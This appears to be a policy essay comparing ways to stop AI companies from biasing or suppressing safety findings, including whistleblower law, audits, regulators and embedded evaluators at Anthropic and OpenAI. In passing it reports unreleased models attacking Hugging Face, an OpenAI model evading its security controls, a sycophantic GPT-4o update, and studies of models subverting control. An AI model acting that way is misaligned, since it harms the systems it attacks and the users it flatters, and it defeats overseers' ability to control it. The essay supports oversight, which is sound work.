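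Some people want to keep the most capable models inside the companies and give outsiders access only through specialised products. Anthropic's spokesperson objected that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Unreleased models had carried out the attack on Hugging Face. Keeping models internal would also make the companies' findings harder to check, because evaluators such as METR would lose evidence from public use.

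## Which remedies fit which failure

A remedy for findings capture has to produce an accurate result that nobody has yet, while a remedy for decision capture has to keep people from ignoring or suppressing a result that already exists. Most proposals for AI companies do only one of these.

| Remedy | Failure it fits | How it could help | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent funding | Findings capture | Pays researchers who don't depend on the company | Public or charitable money, from funders with views of their own |
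| Model access for outsiders | Findings capture | Lets other people repeat a test | Staff time, computing power, risk of leaks |
| Tests and thresholds fixed in advance | Findings capture | Removes choices that a hopeful researcher could bend | Tests go out of date |
| Disclosure of interests | Findings capture | Tells readers when to be wary | Very little |
| Protection for employees who report risks | Decision capture | Lets a witness speak safely | Mistaken reports, leaked secrets |
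| Duty to disclose internal results | Decision capture | Takes away the option of withholding them | A reason not to run the study |
| Board committee that can stop a release | Decision capture | Gives a warning a second, more powerful audience | Delays |
| Outside audits | Mainly decision capture | Compare internal records with public claims | Fees and staff time |
| Regulators' power to demand documents | Decision capture | Reaches files the company wouldn't volunteer | Legal work, and staff who write less down |
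| Court disclosure | Decision capture | Forces out files and sworn testimony | Legal fees and years of delay |
| Embedded evaluators | Both | Can repeat tests and read internal documents | Exposure of trade secrets |

Each kind of remedy is more useful when the other is also in place. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company's models pose 100 serious dangers. Bias keeps its researchers from noticing 30 of them, and executives withhold half of the other 70, so the public hears about 35. Ending only the withholding would raise that to 70. Ending only the bias would raise it to 50, because executives would still withhold half of the 100. Ending both would raise it to 100, a gain of 65, which is more than the separate gains of 35 and 15 combined.

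Which remedy to try first depends on which failure is more common. If bias hid 70 of 100 dangers and executives withheld a tenth of the rest, the public would hear about 27. Ending the withholding would raise that to 30, while ending the bias would raise it to 90.

### Remedies for biased findings

Independent funding would have helped most in the tobacco case, where the companies paid for research that drew attention away from cigarettes. A fund outside their control could pay for research on smoke instead. California has such a fund, financed by a cigarette tax, and it supported some of Bero's work on the industry.

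*How Do AI Companies Fine-Tune Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) recommends something similar for AI. Ten of the 17 AI policy experts interviewed for the paper named the capture of academics as a way for the industry to gain influence. But funding doesn't give researchers access to models that a company hasn't released. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months in 2026, and it still needs the companies' permission to test their internal systems. Independent funders can also skew research in the same way as industrial selection, because a charity that worries about AI may prefer to fund researchers who share its worries.

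Model access would have been more useful in the dispute over how persuasive GPT-4o is. OpenAI dismissed a test with worrying results as flawed, but didn't explain the flaw. An outside group with the model and the test materials could have run a corrected version.

Outside evaluators often get limited access, little information and not much time, according to Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026). The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access without defining the term. OpenAI changed GPT-5.5's safeguards after the UK AI Security Institute had tested them, and the institute couldn't properly test the final version before the release in April 2026 (Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026)). OpenAI said its own outside testers had confirmed that the new safeguards worked.

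Replication would have done little to stop Exxon from misleading the public. Independent scientists were already modelling the climate, and their forecasts were about as accurate as the company's. Another model in 1985 would have confirmed what Exxon's scientists knew, but the company could still have bought advertisements calling the science unsettled. The independent research did limit the damage, because anyone who doubted the advertisements could read the IPCC's reports. Outsiders have no comparable independent research to consult when only the developer can run an AI model.

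Fixing tests in advance, by contrast, limits what the company's own researchers can do. Suppose a model has a dangerous ability that can be tested in five defensible ways, each with a 30% chance of missing it. A team that commits to one test beforehand keeps that 30% chance, but a team that tries all five and reports the most reassuring result has an 83% chance of missing the danger, if the results are independent. The second team doesn't have to lie, because it will usually have a respectable reason to prefer the reassuring test.

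Anthropic's staff survey on automated research shows both the value and the limits of such a rule. The company followed up only with the five people who had given alarming answers. A plan written beforehand could have required it to follow up with some of the other eleven as well. But the plan would also have committed Anthropic to the survey's leading questions, since the company would have written those in advance too.

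Fixed tests also go out of date. OpenAI's existing tests didn't cover the behaviour of the long-running model that evaded its security controls, and the company had to build new ones based on the failures. A sensible rule would let a company add tests freely but require it to explain publicly when it drops one or moves a threshold. Without such a rule, a threshold fixed in advance lasts only as long as the company wants to keep it, as Anthropic showed when it dropped its pledge to pause.

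Disclosing interests is the easiest remedy, and it would have helped readers of the passive-smoking reviews, because industry ties were the only factor Barnes and Bero measured that predicted a review's conclusion. It adds almost nothing to a system card, since readers already know who wrote it. Even after learning of a tie, a reader doesn't know how wrong the finding is or, in rare cases, whether it is wrong at all.

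### Employees who report risks

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, protects employees of AI developers from retaliation if their job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. They can report to the state attorney general, federal authorities or their managers if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

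The two OpenAI employees who reportedly warned executives about monitoring might have met that standard, though they would probably have needed a lawyer to be sure. SB 53 doesn't protect people who talk to journalists, as several OpenAI workers did.

A bigger problem is that protection from retaliation helps when fear keeps employees silent, but the two employees did speak up, and their warning reached the top of the company. A better fit is another part of SB 53, which requires large developers to run an anonymous channel for such reports and pass them to their officers and directors at least every quarter. Directors who learned of the warning in the spring could have asked why nothing had changed.

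The law also shifts the burden of proof to the company once an employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. This could matter in disputes like the one over OpenAI's October dismissals, but only if the employee had made a report that the law covers.

Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would extend protection across the United States and include contractors. It would also stop companies from making people sign away these rights in employment contracts. AI employees had complained about such agreements in a 2024 open letter.

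Whistleblower laws can't expose a bias that people don't notice in themselves. In the valuation experiment by Moore and colleagues, the advisers badly underestimated their own bias. Legal protection wouldn't have led them to disclose it, because they thought they had almost nothing to report.

These laws also have drawbacks. Employees may be mistaken, and investigating their reports takes time. Some employees may give trade secrets to officials who can't keep them safe. A company might respond by telling fewer people about its problems.

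### Disclosure, boards and audits

A duty to disclose internal results would make it harder to suppress a study like Meta's Project Mercury. Meta would have had to publish the pilot but could have explained why it distrusted the result. Readers could have judged that explanation five years before a court filing made the study public.

A duty to disclose could lead a company to avoid studies it might have to publish. The lawyer at Brown & Williamson advised something similar when he feared courts would see the company's research. A duty to disclose therefore works best alongside a duty to run certain tests. Companies could also register studies before starting them, as drug companies must for most clinical trials. Outsiders would then at least know a study had existed and could ask what became of it.

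SB 53 imposes a limited duty of this kind. Large developers must publish summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a new model. They must also send summaries of the risks from models they use internally to the state, and report certain serious incidents within 15 days. The companies write these summaries themselves, so they could reframe the findings. The law bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is trivial for a company valued at over $1 trillion.

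Board committees can stop a release before it does harm, which disclosure can't do. OpenAI said in 2024 that its Safety and Security Committee could delay a launch until the company had dealt with safety concerns. The committee would have been little use against the sycophantic GPT-4o update, because testers' vague sense that something was off was unlikely to reach the board. It could have been more useful in May 2024, when safety staff pleaded for more time and executives wouldn't move the date, but OpenAI was only setting up the committee that month.

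Directors depend largely on executives for information, and they can choose not to use their powers. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an outside review of the company's August 2026 risk report but didn't. Stopping a release by mistake is also expensive, as OpenAI's weeks without GPT-6.1 suggest, so a careful director may want stronger evidence than a worried researcher can supply.

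Outside audits could give directors that evidence. An auditor who compared Meta's internal survey with its published one would have seen that the company left out the 55% of users with mild problematic use. Spotting the omission takes access to both documents but little expertise in psychology. Illinois's SB 315 provides for outside audits of AI developers from 2028. Companies will probably have launched many more models by then, since OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra less than three months apart.

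It also matters who hires the auditor. In Moore and colleagues' experiment, professional auditors who imagined working for the company approved its accounts more often than those who imagined working for an investor. An audit meant to expose capture of a company's decisions could therefore have its own findings captured. Having a regulator choose the auditor and bill the company would reduce this risk, though the regulator would need enough expertise to choose well.

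### Regulators and courts

The European Union has the strongest legal powers so far. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents from their developers, test the models itself or through independent experts, and restrict or withdraw a model from the European market. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

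An official with the power to demand internal documents and question executives could have obtained Exxon's 1982 briefing, compared it with the company's later advertisements, and asked executives to explain the difference. But the official would have had to know that the briefing existed or write a request broad enough to include it. Document requests also miss anything that nobody wrote down, and a regulator with wide powers gives companies another reason to keep concerns about possible flaws out of emails.

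The AI Act applies to models that companies place on the European market. It is less clear how far the Commission can look into models that a company uses only internally, such as those that attacked Hugging Face.

Courts have been the most productive source of evidence about decision capture. Lawsuits opened the tobacco companies' files and produced the Meta documents on Project Mercury. But lawsuits are very slow. Tobacco executives began their joint research programme in 1954, and most of their documents came out in the 1990s. Meta ended its pilot in 2020, and the plaintiffs described it in November 2025. A lawsuit also usually requires that someone has already been harmed, and a settlement can end it before a judge decides what the company knew, as happened in the states' case against Meta.

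If a company's researchers were sincerely wrong, its files will contain no accurate memo for courts or regulators to find. Courts and regulators can still obtain the raw data and ask an expert to reanalyse it. Reanalysis exposed the altered results in the Japanese study of passive smoking, although one of the study's investigators, not a court, provided the data.

### Embedded evaluators

Embedded evaluators could in principle deal with both failures. Someone who works inside a company can repeat its tests, which may expose findings capture, and read its internal documents, which may expose decision capture. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that outside evaluators have usually tested a model shortly before its release, but the attack on Hugging Face involved models much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on how a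 company monitors its models, which an outsider can't learn by testing the finished product.

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to embedded evaluators. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match this with "employee-like access". Later that month Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, agreeing to independent assessments of their safety controls. The Associated Press reported that the accord also covers internal controls and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, so a company that broke it would risk embarrassment but no legal penalty.

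The agreements since then differ widely:

| Arrangement | What evaluators may see | What they may publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, from October | Internal systems, on roughly the same terms as Anthropic's own risk staff | Their own assessments without approval, minus narrow redactions |
| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI, July to August | Internal code, documents and some technical staff | A broad summary, with redactions |
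| Apollo Research at OpenAI, four months | Code, data, training results and partly trained models relevant to agreed claims | Two reports, with redactions |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Some findings, though OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |
| METR at OpenAI, first phase | Models and records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Findings, with redactions |
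| Transluce at OpenAI, six weeks from December | A handful of models, selected tests, records of past runs and safety documents | A report on released models only, with redactions |

None of the published terms lets an evaluator stop a training run or a release. At most, evaluators can embarrass a company or alert its board.

### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic gave six METR employees work laptops, office space and access to its internal tools. METR can assess the company's incidents and safety practices as well as its models, and Anthropic can't block publication, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. This broad scope makes the agreement the best suited to finding decision capture. If an Anthropic executive dismissed a warning like the one at OpenAI, METR would have a fair chance of hearing about it, because Anthropic has encouraged employees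 to share information with the evaluators as they would with colleagues.

Anthropic can still remove customer data, legally privileged information and some details of its model design. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that METR is allowed to describe the nature of each removal and say publicly whether it thought the removal was justified.

The exception for privileged information could be important. Lawyers managed some of the tobacco industry's research, and a former Meta researcher testified that lawyers reviewed sensitive studies at every stage. Involving a lawyer doesn't automatically make a safety finding privileged, but it gives a company an argument for removing it. METR's right to object publicly is a useful check if METR can say enough for readers to understand what was removed.

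Anthropic compared the arrangement to banking, where regulators keep permanent inspectors in the largest banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs replied in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that large banks get whole teams of examiners with decades of practice. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he said. Bank examiners also work for a government that can punish the bank, and METR has no such power.

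Six evaluators may be enough to find a widespread bias but not a single suppressed warning, unless an employee tells them where to look. If they have time to read a random fifth of a company's risk documents, they have a 20% chance of reading the one memo that records an override. If the company's researchers made the same kind of biased choice in five separate reports, the evaluators have about a 67% chance of reading at least one of those reports.

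METR is the only evaluator with this much access at Anthropic. The company has three levels of access, and SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, is among those at the lowest. SecureBio conducts narrow reviews and needs Anthropic's permission to publish them. The generous terms of the METR agreement therefore don't apply to every outside test that Anthropic mentions in a system card.

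### The summer pilot at OpenAI

OpenAI's first embedded evaluation ran from 21 July to 11 August. One researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research examined how OpenAI monitors its own AI agents. OpenAI staff accompanied them on site, and the researchers used company devices that never left the building.

OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary in late October. OpenAI had the right to redact sensitive information from the summary. The evaluators couldn't independently disclose redactions, although they could in some earlier evaluations, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI said it had fixed the problems that affected its working safeguards, but METR and Redwood hadn't verified this.

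When METR reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report in 2025, it saw both the redacted and unredacted drafts and commented publicly on Anthropic's choices.

The pilot probably helped against findings capture, because two outsiders checked a system that OpenAI's own staff had built and gave the company a detailed account of the system's weaknesses. But OpenAI's executives could ignore the 61-page account or keep it private. An evaluator who can report fully only to the company may prevent the capture of findings while creating the conditions for the capture of decisions.

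METR and Redwood agreed to these terms and said they expected more openness in future. That was a reasonable compromise for a first trial, since they might otherwise have had no access.

### OpenAI's November agreements

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four groups. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI linked the agreements to its commitments under the White House Accord. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, noticed that OpenAI didn't mention Altman's September promise, and thought the terms fell short of it. He was still glad that credible groups would do valuable work that OpenAI wasn't forced to allow.

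Apollo Research is sending six people to OpenAI for four months. Their main question, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), is whether models try to subvert the mechanisms that keep them, or their successors, under control. Apollo will examine the models' training, their behaviour in tests and during internal use, and whether anyone reading their reasoning could detect such attempts. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI can withhold material because of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property, but has agreed not to withhold it merely because it is unflattering. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may speak to, though Apollo can suggest names.

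Apollo also can't publish information from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

Suppose an employee tells Apollo that executives dismissed a warning similar to the one in the emails about monitoring. Apollo would have to find emails showing this or ask OpenAI to confirm the story. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could report that OpenAI had refused to confirm a statement, but readers might never learn what the statement was. The rule protects OpenAI from gossip and honest misunderstandings, which is reasonable, but it also gives the company control over the evidence most likely to reveal decision capture.

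Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is unusually open about the pilot's terms. Transluce, a non-profit research group, will review OpenAI's tests for problems such as deception and reward hacking. It says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's, but it can request more and will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused. Transluce takes no payment, although OpenAI covers its computing costs and must approve the staff Transluce sends.

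OpenAI's agreement with Transluce bars it from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is a serious gap because outsiders have no other way to study those models. But Transluce will give its full, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and can take disputes directly to the committee. This agreement has the clearest path of any from an outside evaluator to people who could delay a release. The committee would still have to act, and the public might not know if it didn't.

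METR's first assessment at OpenAI will look for misbehaviour that the company's tests and monitors missed during its largest reinforcement learning run. METR will set its own priorities within that run. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope was narrower than METR had proposed in October, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The magazine discloses that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI.

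Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of AI models, will help OpenAI's researchers monitor and debug training. Mowshowitz thought this looked much like contract work. He also noted a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. A firm that refuses such an offer has shown some independence, but it could still be reluctant to offend a possible future buyer.

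As announced, all four projects concern the behaviour of models and the quality of OpenAI's tests and monitoring. None is meant to examine whether executives listened to their researchers. The November agreements are therefore a promising remedy for capture of findings but a poor one for capture of decisions, which was the more likely failure in the case of the ignored emails.

Critics focused on the evaluators' access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Tomek Korbak, one of the researchers OpenAI dismissed in October, called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise". OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expected to deepen the relationships. It also said evaluators could ask to speak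 to employees who weren't on the approved list.

Access is also of little use without enough time. When METR and an outside colleague investigated the Hugging Face attack, they spent only six days on site over three visits. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than a human researcher's.

### The case for confidentiality

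The companies have good reasons to keep some things secret. An evaluator who works at several companies could carry one company's methods to another, even by accident, and METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. Publishing a security flaw before the company has fixed it would help attackers. In its principles for outside assessors, OpenAI asks for time to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Security researchers commonly accept such a delay, and it does no harm if it has a firm end date.

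Attackers can target evaluators too. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key it used to access public models and had later probed its systems. It believes they got no sensitive information. But a small non-profit that holds the secrets of several AI companies will attract skilled thieves, and protecting itself will take money it could have spent on research.

Model design is the hardest case, because the same fact can be both the trade secret and the danger. The researchers OpenAI dismissed had raised concerns about new designs that could make models more capable but harder to understand, according to Hindustan Times. Anthropic's agreement with METR restricts information about model designs because Anthropic considers that information especially likely to leak. If a new design made a model's reasoning impossible to read, an evaluator might be unable to explain why its monitoring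 had stopped working.

An evaluator can often report that a danger exists without describing the design that causes it. Where that isn't possible, the evaluator could give the full version to a board committee or a regulator and tell the public it has done so. The right to say that a redaction changed the conclusions protects readers and reveals almost no secrets. METR has a version of this right at Anthropic, and Apollo and Transluce have one at OpenAI, but METR and Redwood did not have it in the summer pilot.

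The need for confidentiality doesn't justify letting companies choose their own evaluators. A company can decline to renew an agreement with a group that embarrasses it, and Transluce has yet to settle the terms of a fuller assessment planned for 2027. Even if evaluators are honest, companies might keep inviting back the groups whose methods find the fewest problems, and the evaluators would then go through the same selection as the companies' own researchers.

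Transformer complained in April that companies had no obligation to listen to outside evaluators, and the agreements since then haven't changed that. Giving evaluators a veto over releases would solve this problem, but a group that could block a release worth billions of dollars would come under enormous pressure, and nobody elected METR or Apollo to weigh a model's benefits against its risks. The European Commission is better placed to hold a veto because it answers to elected governments and developers can challenge its decisions in court.
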